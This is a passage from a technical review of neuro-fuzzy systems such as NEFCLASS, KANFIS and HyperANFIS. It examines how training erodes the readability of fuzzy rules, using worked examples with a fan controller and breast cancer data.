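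| NEFCON (1993) | a full set of rules, thinned out, or an empty one | labels | reward and punishment |
| NEFCLASS (1995) | grid cells that contain examples | classes | heuristic error signal |
| NEFPROX (1997) | grid cells that contain examples | labels | heuristic error signal |

In their usual form, these designs all share fuzzy sets between rules. Lin and Lee combined self-organising maps, a clustering method, with competitive learning to find rules, and added heuristics for merging and removing them. GARIC, by Berenji and Khedkar, adjusts a controller's fuzzy sets using a single score of the controller's performance. Kim and Kasabov class GARIC as a method for tuning the curves of fuzzy sets rather than for finding rules, so somebody has to supply the rules.

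The three systems whose names begin with NEF come from Detlef Nauck, Kruse and their colleagues in Germany. Their dates in the table are those of the first paper under each name in Nauck's *List of Publications* (2002). Nauck's page *Software* describes NEFPROX as a model for function approximation, so it outputs numbers, while NEFCLASS outputs classes.

NEFCON shows how far labelled conclusions can go towards a readable controller. It learns without examples of the right action. The user defines a "fuzzy error", which measures how bad the current state of the machine is, and the direction of the correct action must also be known. One version starts with every combination of input sets paired with every output label, and then

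1. deletes the rules that push the machine in the wrong direction;
2. picks one rule at random from each group with identical conditions at every control step, and charges it with a share of the error in proportion to its firing strength;
3. keeps the rule with the smallest total error in each group, and drops rules that hardly ever fire.

A tuning phase follows, which widens the condition sets of rules that pushed the right way and narrows those of the others.

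Nürnberger and colleagues tried this on a simulated two-mass system, such as a spring with a damper. Three inputs with three sets each and five output labels give 135 candidate rules. After three short learning runs and three tuning runs, 25 rules remained, and the controller followed the desired course well, though a little unsteadily. They print all 25 rules and conclude that the rule base "is always interpretable".

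Each rule is short, and the vocabulary is tiny. But in the three rules where the first input is negative and the second is zero, the output goes from negative to positive and back to negative as the third input goes from negative through zero to positive. An engineer would probably struggle to explain that pattern, which may well result from the random choice of rules and the short learning runs. Parts of the list make little sense as knowledge about a spring, even though the list looks interpretable because it is small and its labels are in order.

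### NEFCLASS

NEFCLASS, short for neuro-fuzzy classification, uses rules whose conclusions are class names, which removes the conflict between readable conclusions and trainable ones. *Enhancing Rule Interestingness for Neuro-fuzzy Systems* (Wittmann, Ruhland and Eichholz, 1999), which applies NEFCLASS to data from a bank and a car manufacturer, describes a network with three layers: the inputs, one unit per rule, and one unit per class. The fuzzy sets sit on the connections between inputs and rules, where an ordinary network has weights. Each rule connects to exactly one class, and that connection has no weight, so a rule's influence depends only on how well a case meets its conditions.

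Klawonn and Nauck describe the calculation in *Automatically Determine Initial Fuzzy Partitions for Neuro-Fuzzy Classifiers*. A rule's firing strength is the smallest membership among its conditions, a class receives the largest strength among its rules, and the class with the highest value is chosen. Suppose a tumour's cell size is large to degree 0.8 and its chromatin score is large to degree 0.6. The rule "if cell size is large and chromatin is large, then malignant" fires at 0.6, and if the best benign rule reaches only 0.3, the answer is malignant. A person can trace that answer to one rule, and even to one condition in it. ANFIS blends all its rules, so its answers can't be traced as simply.

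The example comes from the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which Kruse, Klawonn and Nauck all use. It has 699 cases, 458 benign and 241 malignant. Each case has nine cell features, scored from 1 to 10.

**Laying out the sets.** Either the user or an algorithm can choose the number of sets for each variable. Klawonn and Nauck sort the cases by one variable and look for the cut points that best separate the classes, as measured by entropy, which is zero when an interval contains a single class. They keep adding intervals while each new one lowers the entropy by at least a fixed percentage. Each interval gets a triangular set that peaks at its centre and falls to zero at the centres of its neighbours (the outermost sets stay at 1 up to the edge). The sets are labelled afterwards, so "large" refers to a range of values that helped separate the classes, and a pathologist might draw the line elsewhere.

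NEFCLASS finds rules with a modified form of Wang and Mendel's method. For each variable in a training case, it picks the fuzzy set to which the value belongs most, and these sets become the conditions of a candidate rule. A case with cell size 9, bare nuclei 2 and chromatin 8, for example, gives the conditions "large", "small" and "large". Three sets for each of nine variables allow 19,683 combinations, but 699 cases produce at most 699 candidates. The program then ranks the candidates by a performance measure, which is higher for rules that fire strongly on cases of their own class and weakly on others. The automatic version keeps the best rules for each class, enough to cover every training case.

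**Adjusting the sets.** Each class unit compares its value with the correct one and sends the difference back to its rules, as in backpropagation. The program then adjusts the fuzzy sets by a rule of thumb, without using a gradient. If a rule should have fired more strongly, the program moves the set being adjusted towards the case's value and widens it. If the rule should have fired less, the program moves the set away and narrows it. Suppose "large" is a triangle from 4 to 10 with its peak at 7. A malignant case with cell size 5 belongs to it only to degree 0.33. Moving the peak to 6.7 and the left foot to 3.4 raises this to 0.48. The program adds up these changes over all the cases, applies them, and repeats the cycle, checking the error on a separate validation set as it goes.

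So far nothing protects the words. What sets NEFCLASS apart from ANFIS, which has no such limits, is a list of constraints on every adjustment. Kruse gives five:

- the parameters stay valid, so a triangle's left foot cannot pass its peak;
- neighbouring sets overlap;
- the sets keep their relative positions;
- the sets stay symmetrical;
- the memberships of every value add up to 1.

Keeping the order means that "small" can never end up above "large", and the last constraint prevents gaps in coverage. The constraints may also block a change that would have lowered the error. Nauck argues that interpretability is a key feature of fuzzy systems, so the learning algorithm must not affect what the trained system means. The five constraints don't fully ensure this. None of them ties a set to its starting position, so "small" and "large" can move up the scale together without violating any of them.

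Finally, the program prunes the classifier. It tries deleting the variable with the least influence on the classification, rules that seldom decide a case, conditions that seldom determine the strength of their rule, and very wide fuzzy sets, which exclude almost nothing. It reverses any deletion that makes the classifier worse. Wittmann and colleagues write that these steps aim mainly at accuracy and have serious problems, but they don't say what the problems are.

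The results on the Wisconsin data depend heavily on the set-up:

| Set-up | Rules | Variables | Error on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruse's example | 2 | 2 | 4.58% (cross-validation) |
| Klawonn and Nauck, automatic sets | 4 | 3 | 4.17% |
| Klawonn and Nauck, two sets per variable | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Klawonn and Nauck, three sets per variable | 18 | 4 | 5.14% |

Kruse reports errors of 3.95% for discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, and 4.90% for the decision-tree program C4.5. NEFCLASS is about as accurate as these, so its advantage has to come from its rules. The gap between 4.17% and 5.14% amounts to three or four patients in a test set of about 350, so the four-rule and 18-rule classifiers are practically equal in accuracy. The 8% error is a real loss of accuracy, and it came from a choice the user made before learning started.

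Kruse's classifier has two short rules. A case is benign if uniformity of cell size is small and bare nuclei is "fuzzy0", and malignant if uniformity of cell size is large. A surgeon could check these rules for plausibility, which is Kruse's stated aim, except for "fuzzy0". This version treated the bare nuclei scores as unordered categories, so the set could not be called low or high, and the program gave it a numbered name. One of the three conditions therefore can't be understood without looking at the set itself.

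The four rules from the automatic version are all in words. Three of them lead to "malignant":

- if bare nuclei is large and bland chromatin is large;
- if cell size is large and bland chromatin is large;
- if cell size is large, bare nuclei is small and bland chromatin is large.

The last of these rules can never change an answer. It adds one condition to the rule before it, and since a rule's strength is its smallest membership, it never fires more strongly than the shorter rule. The class takes the larger of the two strengths. Someone reading the list would reasonably conclude that small bare nuclei point towards cancer when the cells are large, but the classifier makes no such link. The rule remained after what Klawonn and Nauck call exhaustive pruning.

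NEFCLASS's rules were much less readable on bigger problems. Wittmann and colleagues used bank data covering about 180,000 customers and 21 variables to predict who would respond to a mailing about a credit card. NEFCLASS produced 242 rules, each using all 21 variables. A separate program that joins neighbouring rules reduced these to 48, with 17.5 variables on average, and dropping the rules that covered few cases left 16. Wittmann and colleagues write that ease of understanding "remains a much-acclaimed desire rather than a proven fact". Nauck himself recommends neuro-fuzzy systems especially for smaller problems without complex relationships between variables, such as the Wisconsin data, where two variables nearly suffice.

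### KANFIS

Recent designs try to handle many inputs and still produce rules. Yong, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *KANFIS*, combine ANFIS with the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a neural network that learns a function of one variable on each connection and adds up the results. In KANFIS, rule j computes

hⱼ = e₁ⱼ(x₁) + e₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + eₙⱼ(xₙ)

where each e is a sum of a few membership functions for one input. The output is a weighted sum of the h values plus a constant. ANFIS would multiply the memberships. Each rule also has its own membership functions, so "low" in one rule need not be "low" in another.

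The number of rules in ANFIS grows exponentially with the number of inputs because its full grid has a rule for every combination of the inputs' curves. Yong and colleagues instead blame the product, and show that the number of parameters in KANFIS grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. But the same is true of a product system with a fixed number of cluster rules, because each new input adds one curve to each rule.

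What the sum does change is the meaning of "and". One of the rules that Yong and colleagues extracted from a model of a power station says that if the exhaust vacuum is low and the humidity is low, the output changes by

0.2038 × (2.31 × membership in low vacuum + 1.61 × membership in low humidity)

If the air is completely dry but the vacuum is not low at all, the rule still adds 0.33. Each condition contributes separately, like points in a score, although a reader would expect the rule to require both.

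If KANFIS has a single layer, which Yong and colleagues say is often enough, collecting the terms for each input leaves one curve per input, and the output is the sum of these curves. This makes the model very readable, perhaps more so than the rules do, since a person can plot a handful of curves and ignore the rules. But the effect of one input can then never depend on another. A single-layer KANFIS could not make the fan respond more strongly to heat when the air is humid, which a small ANFIS does easily. Yong and colleagues offer a proof that the single-layer version can approximate any continuous function, but it assumes that some sum of one-variable functions is close to the target, and no such sum exists even for the product of two inputs. Stacking several layers removes this limit, but the later layers then use fuzzy sets over sums from the layer below, and no everyday words describe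 those sets.

The tests compare KANFIS with an ordinary neural network, two versions of ANFIS and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network. Three of the main datasets show the pattern, here for KANFIS with ordinary fuzzy sets:

| Data | KANFIS | Multilayer perceptron | ANFIS, grid | ANFIS, clusters | Kolmogorov-Arnold network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station (typical error, lower is better) | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
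| Spam (accuracy) | 93.8% | 91.8% | could not train | 88.3% | did not finish |
| Health risk (accuracy) | 79.3% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 68.5% | 77.8% |

KANFIS is competitive throughout, but it does not outperform all its competitors on the power station data, contrary to the claim made for it. Yong and colleagues attribute the weak results of the cluster version of ANFIS to its partition. That version also uses a different kind of fuzzy set, with an upper and a lower curve, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. On the power station data, the cluster version does as well as the grid version.

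Yong and colleagues measure readability only by counting the features in each rule. Without extra penalty terms in the error measure, training produces rules that use every available feature. Adding these terms reduces the average number of features per rule by up to 63.94%, on the spam data. Those data have 57 features, so a typical rule still has about 20 conditions, while Yong and colleagues consider two or three ideal. Counting features also cannot detect whether a fuzzy set labelled "low" still represents low values after training.

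Yong and colleagues judge for themselves whether the rules are meaningful. They print the six most important rules from each of two models, which they had trained with fewer rules "to better highlight interpretability", and match every rule to a statement from the engineering or medical literature. They conclude that the rules are consistent with expert knowledge, but some of the matches are doubtful. One health rule has the condition "if age is high" and a negative weight for the high-risk class, so the rule by itself lowers the high-risk score. Yet they explain it by saying that advanced age increases cardiovascular risk. The explanation could still be right if the rule lowers the other classes' scores even more, but the paper gives only the one weight. The variables and risk levels also appear to come from a public dataset on pregnant women, and studies of heart disease in the general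 population are a poor guide to their risks.

The power station rules have a similar problem. Yong and colleagues say that humidity raises the output, but the weights in the six printed rules add up to about +0.20 for fully low humidity and +0.05 for fully high humidity, which suggests that humidity lowers it. The omitted rules may reverse this, and the private curves make the sums only approximate, but a reader with only the printed rules cannot settle the question. The paper reports no test in which anyone else tried to use the rules.

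## What training does to the fuzzy sets and rules

A rule base can start with few rules and sensible labels and still lose its meaning when an algorithm fits it to data. One of the main reservations in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), a critical essay on the field, is that fuzzy systems derived from data "easily lose one of their main advantages", their interpretability. This happens in several ways, most of which leave signs that a person can look for in the trained parameters.

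The fan controller can show most of them, even without humidity. It now has one rule for cool rooms and one for warm rooms, and training starts with the same temperature curves as before, centred at 10 °C and 30 °C with width 10.

### Sets that merge, swap places or leave gaps

In this invented example, suppose that after training "cool" has its centre at 19 °C and "warm" at 21 °C, both with width 14. A room at 25 °C is then cool to degree 0.91 and warm to degree 0.96, so the two conditions mean nearly the same thing. Even a room at 5 °C is warm to degree 0.52.

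Merging the curves can reduce the error. Suppose each rule ends in a constant, and the operator's readings lie on a straight line: 40% at 10 °C, 45% at 15 °C and so on up to 60% at 30 °C. With the starting curves, least squares gives 37.5% for the cool rule and 62.5% for the warm rule, which are plausible settings. The sum of squared errors is about 1.7, because a blend of two constants follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Moving the curves closer together or widening them straightens the S. With the merged curves the error is practically zero, so gradient descent moves toward them.

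Readings that jump from slow to fast near 20 °C have the opposite effect, since the error falls when the curves narrow and move apart. Suppose "cool" ends up centred at 5 °C and "warm" at 35 °C, both with width 3. A room at 20 °C belongs to each set only to degree 0.000004, which leaves a wide gap in coverage. The gap shows only in the memberships before normalisation, not in the output. After normalisation, the cool rule has 97% of the weight at 19 °C and the warm rule has 97% at 21 °C, although neither word applies to either room. Kruse warns that somebody has to check for such gaps after training.

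He adds that the sets can change independently of each other and swap order. In the merged example, "cool" would end up above "warm" if each curve moved by just over one degree. Comparing the centres reveals the swap. Renaming the two sets restores the order but not the knowledge an expert put in, because the rule written for cool rooms now applies to the warmer ones. Kruse advises particular care when a person wrote the initial rules and wants to interpret the controller after training.

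Comparing centres isn't always enough, though. Suppose "cool" keeps its centre of 19 °C and width of 14, and "warm" has a centre of 21 °C and a width of 5. The centres are in the right order, but a room at 30 °C is cool to degree 0.73 and warm only to degree 0.20. "Warm" has the higher membership only between about 20.5 and 22.1 °C. Klose's (2004) doctoral thesis from Magdeburg, *Partially Supervised Learning of Fuzzy Classification Rules*, gives a definition of order that catches this case. One set is larger than another if there is a point above which its membership is never the lower of the two, and below which it is never the higher. No such point exists here, because the wide curve lies above the narrow one on both sides of that range.

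### Private copies of one word

If every rule has its own copy of "warm", training adjusts each copy separately to reduce the error. Copies that start at 30 °C may end at 24 °C in one rule and 33 °C in another, and the printed rules will still use the same word for both. The sign of this is an input with more curves than words for them.

Designers accept this risk because sharing fuzzy sets between rules can reduce accuracy, and Klose explains one way this happens in classifiers. For example, two rules might be "if the room is warm and humid, open the window" and "if the room is warm and dry, keep it shut". Their firing strengths are warm × humid and warm × dry. Because the degree of warmth is the same in both, it can never decide which rule wins. Klose proves that this holds for every standard formula for "and".

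The result implies that a full grid of rules with shared sets, where the strongest rule alone decides the class, is a lookup table of rectangular cells, apart from some ties that can occur when "and" is the minimum. The edges of the cells lie where the curves of neighbouring sets cross, and the shape of the curves elsewhere does not affect the decision. Such a classifier can only approximate a diagonal boundary between two classes with a staircase of many small cells. Private sets remove this restriction, which is why Klose prefers them.

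He doesn't think they must ruin the labels. If there are few rules and the sets on each input stay in order, a person can still describe the sets, if necessary with phrases such as "slightly smaller than medium". He also points out that sharing doesn't guarantee readable labels, since training can corrupt shared sets too. The merged "cool" and "warm" above are an example.

### Conclusions that make sense only in combination

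When sets merge, the "then" parts of the rules can become meaningless as well. Let the controller with the merged curves end in formulas, where t is the temperature:

- If the room is cool, then speed = 12t − 120.
- If the room is warm, then speed = 152 − 8t.

At 25 °C the cool rule gives 180% and the warm rule gives −48%, neither of which is a possible fan speed. But the controller weights them 0.49 and 0.51, which gives 63%, a sensible setting for a warm room. Its output is also reasonable at other temperatures, with the fan at 34% at 10 °C, 56% at 20 °C and 68% at 30 °C. Someone reading the rules would wrongly conclude that in a warm room the fan slows by 8 percentage points for each degree of warming.

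The error measure depends only on the blended output, so this pair of rules can have the same error as a sensible pair. At equal weights, conclusions of 66 and 66 fit a reading of 66 exactly as well as 180 and −48, or 1,000 and −868. The readings determine the average of the two conclusions well but barely constrain their difference. In the least-squares formula, the columns of the matrix A are nearly proportional, so AᵀA is close to having no inverse, and small changes in the data produce large changes in the fitted conclusions.

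For the straight-line readings, least squares with merged curves and constant conclusions gives −146% for the cool rule and 246% for the warm rule. If the line ran from 39% to 61% instead of from 40% to 60%, the constants would become −166% and 266%. A change of one point at each end of the line therefore shifts each conclusion by about 20 points. With the starting curves, the same change would shift them by a little over one point.

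ANFIS gets these results because it fits all the conclusions jointly. It minimises

Σ (d − Σᵣ w̄ᵣfᵣ)²

where d is the recorded output, w̄ᵣ the normalised strength of rule r and fᵣ its conclusion. The alternative is to fit each rule locally, by minimising a separate sum for every rule:

Σ w̄ᵣ(d − fᵣ)²

This method fits each rule to the readings separately, so other rules can't offset its errors. Each reading counts in proportion to how strongly the rule applies to it. The table compares the two methods on the straight-line readings, using rules with constant conclusions.

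| Centres of the curves | Fitting | Cool rule | Warm rule | Fan at 10, 20 and 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 °C (before training) | joint | 37.5% | 62.5% | 40.5%, 50%, 59.5% |
| 10 and 30 °C | local | 46.0% | 54.0% | 47%, 50%, 53% |
| 19 and 21 °C (merged) | joint | −146% | 246% | 40%, 50%, 60% |
| 19 and 21 °C | local | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

A locally fitted constant is a weighted average of the readings, so it always stays within their range. Local fitting is less accurate, though. The fan reacts too weakly even with well-separated curves, and doesn't react at all with merged ones. This is arguably a better failure because measuring the error reveals it, whereas joint fitting with merged curves produces an accurate controller with rules that shouldn't be trusted. Joint fitting gives readable conclusions and a good fit when the curves are distinct, so most of the damage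 comes from the merged sets.

To find such rules, a reader can compare each rule's conclusion with the range of outputs in the data. Conclusions far outside that range, especially opposite ones in neighbouring rules, almost certainly compensate for each other.

### Rule weights

Some systems also give each rule a weight that multiplies its firing strength. Training these weights is an easy way to make a fuzzy system learn, and it doesn't move the curves. Nauck (2000), in *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, argued that it still changes what the words in the rules mean. Modified fuzzy sets can replace the weights without changing the output, and making that replacement shows how the weights affect the rules.

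The fan controller with its starting curves shows what he meant. If the warm rule has a weight of 0.5, its firing strength halves at every temperature, as if the "warm" curve peaked at 0.5 and no room could ever be fully warm. After normalisation, the warm rule overtakes the cool one at about 23.5 °C instead of 20 °C. In this small controller, the weight has exactly the same effect on the output as moving both curves up by 3.5 °C. The printed rule base still puts "warm" at 30 °C, but the fan behaves as if "warm" were at 33.5 °C.

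Other weights are harder to translate. If a second rule used "warm" without a weight, the same word would stand for two different curves. A weight of 2 implies memberships of up to 2, which no fuzzy set allows. Nauck and Kruse had already raised the problem at a conference in 1998. According to Simiński's *Rule Weights in a Neuro–Fuzzy System with a Hierarchical Domain Partition* (2010), they also showed that weights on conclusions shift and rescale the fuzzy sets there, and that learning can produce negative weights, which make a rule base difficult or impossible to interpret.

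Ishibuchi and Nakashima accepted the equivalence but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if changing a weight amounts to changing a fuzzy set, a designer can leave the sets alone and train only the weights. The curves then stay where a person drew them, and "warm" keeps its meaning. Simiński reports a similar defence by Jahromi and Taheri, who saw an advantage in adjusting one number per rule during training instead of several.

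Klose finds the two positions contradictory and doubts that either is simply right, because interpretability is subjective. He adds that changing the curves of the fuzzy sets can reproduce the effect of any positive weight, but changing the weights can reproduce only very specific changes to the curves. Training the weights is therefore much more limited than training the sets, which supports Ishibuchi and Nakashima's position.

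The limit doesn't make weights easy to read. Klose tried different weights on a classifier with nine rules that took the minimum for "and" and had areas where two rules tied. Weights between 0.98 and 1 were enough to assign these areas to one class or the other, which changed much of the class map. Weights between 0.4 and 1 changed the boundaries only slightly more. A reader who judged a weight's importance by its size would get both cases wrong. With normalised strengths, only the ratios between weights matter, so a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.5 without knowing the others.

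Weights are clearly useful when a general rule conflicts with a more specific one. Without weights, the general rule always overrides the specific one, as it did with the redundant breast cancer rule in NEFCLASS. Lowering the general rule's weight lets the specific rule take effect.

Klose also gives weights an exact meaning in one case, by translating a naive Bayes classifier into fuzzy rules. Such a classifier multiplies how common a class is by the probability density of each input value within that class. To turn a density into a membership function, he rescales it so that its peak is 1. The rule's weight collects the scaling factors:

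weight = frequency of the class × product of the peaks of its density curves

Narrow densities are tall, so a rule about a small region gets a larger weight, and so does a rule about a common class. A person can explain both effects, but only for weights calculated this way. Klose notes that naive Bayes and fuzzy classifiers learned from data generally differ quite a lot, because naive Bayes estimates probabilities while most fuzzy learning methods are designed to make correct decisions.

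Simiński defends weights for systems where each rule's conclusion is a triangular set whose position follows a linear formula. The triangle's width v acts as the rule's weight. With one choice of fuzzy implication (the formula that links a rule's condition to its conclusion), a rule with firing strength F contributes in proportion to vF(1 − F/2). This isn't a simple product of v and F, so nobody can move the weight into the conditions, and Simiński concludes that the model stays interpretable. But he says his system uses a different implication, for which his formula is vF/2. That is a simple product, so Nauck's objection still applies.

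His experiments do suggest why designers keep using weights. On a standard gas furnace dataset, his best weighting scheme reduced the error of a three-rule system from 0.208 to 0.176. On a chaotic time series, some schemes reduced the error and others increased it.

### Many inputs and one dominant rule

The effects described so far can occur with only one or two inputs. With dozens of inputs, a single rule tends to dominate even before training starts. Suppose a case fits rule A to degree 0.9 and rule B to degree 0.8 on every input.

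| Inputs | Strength of rule A | Strength of rule B | Rule A's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 76% |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.0012 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.0000000002 | 99.999% |

The products shrink quickly, which does no harm in itself because normalisation would cancel a factor common to both rules. But one rule's small advantage on each input multiplies across inputs, which widens the gap between the rules. In real data, some inputs favour one rule and some the other, so the gap grows more slowly.

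Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, traced the poor performance of Takagi-Sugeno systems on such data to this effect, and believed that they were the first to do so. With Gaussian curves, the firing strength of rule r is e raised to the power Zᵣ, where

Zᵣ = −Σ (x − c)² / (2σ²)

summed over all the inputs. Normalisation divides this by the total for all rules, which gives

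w̄ᵣ = exp(Zᵣ) / Σ exp(Zᵢ)

This is the softmax function, which neural networks commonly use to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. The shares depend only on the differences between the scores. In an example from the paper, three rules have scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 and receive shares of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. With more inputs, the scores might be −10, −50 and −30. The softmax then saturates, giving the first rule practically all the weight and the other two 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁹.

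Cui and colleagues measured the effect on random data with 5 to 2,000 inputs. They counted a rule as fired if its share exceeded 0.0001. When the curves started with a width of about one standard deviation of the data, the number of fired rules fell rapidly as inputs were added, and adding rules beyond a certain point didn't raise it. Wider curves delayed the decline. They also trained a system with 60 rules on book reviews described by 400 features. A few rules had a large average share, most contributed almost nothing, and training didn't change this.

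Their remedy, HTSK, replaces the sum in Z with an average over the inputs. On fourteen datasets with 10 to 4,955 features, this raised the average accuracy of a 30-rule system from 84.7% to 87.8%. The gain was large for some datasets (86.9% to 93.4% on one with 617 features) and tiny for others, including the one with the most features. With HTSK, nearly every rule fired for every case.

Cui and colleagues note that averaging has the same effect as making every curve wider by a factor of √D, where D is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a curve one standard deviation wide becomes ten standard deviations wide. If "low" is centred one standard deviation below the mean and "high" one above, a value at the centre of "high" then belongs to "low" to degree 0.98. The averaging that keeps one rule from dominating therefore also merges the sets, as with "cool" and "warm". The paper doesn't discuss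 how this affects the meaning of the words.

Another description of the same calculation leaves the curves alone and changes the meaning of "and". For a rule with 100 conditions, the firing strength becomes the hundredth root of the product of the memberships. If a case meets 99 conditions perfectly and one only to degree 0.01, the rule fires at 0.01 under the ordinary product and at 0.955 under HTSK. A reader who takes "and" to mean that all the conditions must hold will therefore misjudge the rule.

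Using the minimum for "and" avoids the shrinking, since Klose shows that adding inputs with the same memberships leaves the minimum unchanged. He still prefers the product for classifiers, because the minimum can produce the ties described above and more jagged class boundaries.

### HyperANFIS and the number of active rules

*HyperANFIS* (Pei, Su and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind KANFIS, treats the dominance of a single rule as a failure of interpretability. It attributes the problem to the geometry of ordinary space, where rules become crowded as features are added. It therefore places the rules in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, which leaves more room for branching structures.

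The model still has five layers, but they do different work:

1. The first maps each case, and the centre of each rule, to a point in hyperbolic space and measures the distances between them.
2. The second turns each distance into a single membership with a Gaussian or bell curve.
3. The third normalises the memberships, as in ANFIS.
4. The fourth computes each rule's conclusion from the position of the case relative to the rule's centre.
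5. The fifth averages the conclusions in hyperbolic space and, for classification, picks the class whose own point lies nearest.

No single input has its own curve, so there is no fuzzy set to label. Pei and colleagues add the words afterwards, by translating the centre of each rule back into the original features and calling each coordinate "high" or "low". They acknowledge that this centre doesn't mark a boundary on each feature, so "mean radius is low" describes one coordinate of a typical case, not a condition that a person can check separately.

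HyperANFIS was more accurate than classical ANFIS and four variants on five classification datasets, averaged over five random seeds. Its average gain over classical ANFIS was 4.7 percentage points, with individual gains ranging from 1.3 points on spam to 11.1 on a set of animal categories. On the breast cancer data, it scored 98.5% and classical ANFIS scored 91.5%.

The claim about readability rests on those breast cancer data. They are not the 699 cases that NEFCLASS used but a related set from Wisconsin, with 569 cases and 30 measurements of cell nuclei in images. Pei and colleagues trained each model with 12 rules and compared them on the validation cases:

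| Measure | Classical ANFIS | HyperANFIS |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of active rules per case | 1.14 | 6.67 |
| Benign and malignant rule centres | 11 and 1 | 7 and 5 |
| Cases where the most used rule dominates | 43% | 26% |
| Average similarity of two rules' activations | 0.006 | 0.432 |

The effective number of rules is calculated from the entropy of the normalised strengths. With the usual formula, it is 1 if one rule has all the weight and 12 if twelve rules share it equally. A value of 1.14 corresponds to a split of about 97% to 3% between two rules, so classical ANFIS nearly always relied on one rule, roughly as expected from the softmax argument for 30 inputs.

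Unlike the accuracy results, these figures all come from a single fixed seed, and the paper doesn't report how much the 11-to-1 split could change with a different one. It is also doubtful that geometry explains the difference. HyperANFIS divides every distance by √D before computing the membership, which is essentially the HTSK remedy, and Cui and colleagues found that this alone makes almost every rule fire. Its training also includes one penalty that pushes the rules towards equal use on average and another that pushes them towards unequal use in individual cases. The appendix describes a version with the same architecture in ordinary space, which would show what the curvature contributes, but the paper reports no results for it.

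Pei and colleagues print six of the twelve rules, with three or four of the 30 features each, and match them to the medical literature. Broadly, the rules associate cancer with large, irregular nuclei rather than small, smooth ones, which is believable. But each rule also uses the features left out, so the printed version is a summary. Each rule also has its own copy of each fuzzy set, and copies with the same label can differ after training. "Worst radius is low" has a centre of −1.32 in one rule, −1.66 in another and −2.37 in two more, apparently in standard deviations from the mean.

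Whether 6.67 active rules are easier to read than 1.14 depends on what the reader wants to do. Pei and colleagues prefer the higher number because fuzzy reasoning should combine evidence gradually, and rules that exclude each other hardly do that. When one rule dominates, it may still fit the case badly, as the cool rule did in the hot, dry room, and a small change in the inputs can abruptly make another rule dominant.

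But one dominant rule makes a single diagnosis simpler to explain, because a doctor could quote it and account for nearly the whole answer. With seven active rules, each over 30 features, the doctor would have to take a weighted average of seven conclusions in a curved space. A rule with 97% of the weight also has to be roughly right by itself, whereas seven rules that share the weight can reach wrong conclusions that offset one another, as 180 and −48 did.

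## Measuring whether the trained rules are still readable

A person can check for most of this damage using only the trained parameters, often with just a calculator. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) reviewed the proposed measures of interpretability and sorted them by whether they concern size or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy sets. Counts such as the number of rules were well established, but there was no widely accepted measure of meaning.

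### Counting

Researchers usually measure readability by counting the rules, the conditions per rule, the inputs, and the fuzzy sets per input. Gacto and colleagues consider the total number of conditions a more complete measure than the number of rules because it also reflects the rules' length. The first NEFCLASS classifier for the bank's mailing had 5,082 conditions in total, and Kruse's breast cancer classifier has three.

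Counting the curves on each input also reveals when rules have their own private curves for the same word. Casillas, Cordón and colleagues say in *Interpretability Improvements to Find the Balance Interpretability-Accuracy in Fuzzy Modeling* that these private fuzzy sets cannot be interpreted at all. Klose is less strict, holding that a person can still describe a few well-ordered ones.

Another measure is the average number of rules that fire per case, counting a rule as fired if its firing strength is above zero. It shows how many rules are needed to explain a single answer, which can be few even if the full list is long. With triangular sets whose memberships add up to 1, each input value belongs to at most two sets, so a full grid fires at most 4 rules for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. With Gaussian curves, every rule always fires a little, so the count needs a cut-off like the one Cui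 and colleagues used. The entropy-based measure in the HyperANFIS paper doesn't need a cut-off.

Unlike Pei and colleagues, Pota and Esposito want few rules to fire for each prediction, because that makes the prediction easier to follow (*Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*).

### Checking the sets and rules for meaning

**Coverage** is the lowest value, over the whole temperature range, of each temperature's highest membership in any set. On a range from 0 to 40 °C, the fan controller's starting curves ("cool" at 10 °C and "warm" at 30 °C, both with width 10) score 0.61. The merged curves (19 °C and 21 °C, both with width 14) score 0.40, with the lowest values at the two ends of the range. Gacto and colleagues describe coverage as the requirement that memberships never be zero. Gaussian curves are never zero, so this test is useful for them only with a threshold such as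 Lee's 0.5.

Each fuzzy set should have at least one value in the input range that belongs to it fully, with a membership degree of 1. A Gaussian membership function always peaks at 1, but training can move the peak out of the range. If "warm" is centered at 45 °C with width 10 after training, and no room is hotter than 40 °C, then no room is warm to a degree above 0.88.

**Order.** Pota and Esposito point out that two Gaussians of different widths always break a strict order such as Klose's, but this matters only if the curves cross a second time within the range of the input. Two such curves, with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths σ₁ and σ₂, cross once between their centres and again at

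(c₁σ₂ − c₂σ₁) / (σ₂ − σ₁)

If "cool" is centered at 10 °C with width 10 and "warm" is centered at 30 °C with width 8, the second crossing is at 110 °C, outside the input range, so the violation is harmless. In the earlier example with widths of 14 and 5, the second crossing is at 22.1 °C, well within the range.

**Consistency.** Rules with similar conditions should have similar conclusions. The merged controller, with its constants of −146% and 246%, fails this test badly. The test requires a measure of how similar two conditions are.

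### Three measures of overlap

Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, list three common ways to measure distinguishability. The first is the highest point that two sets share:

max over x of min(μ_cool(x), μ_warm(x))

The second is the Jaccard index, the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one of them. The third treats each curve as a point given by its centre and width, and measures the distance between the points after rescaling the input to run from 0 to 1:

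√((c₁ − c₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

For the first two, a low value means that the sets are distinct. For the distance, a high value does.

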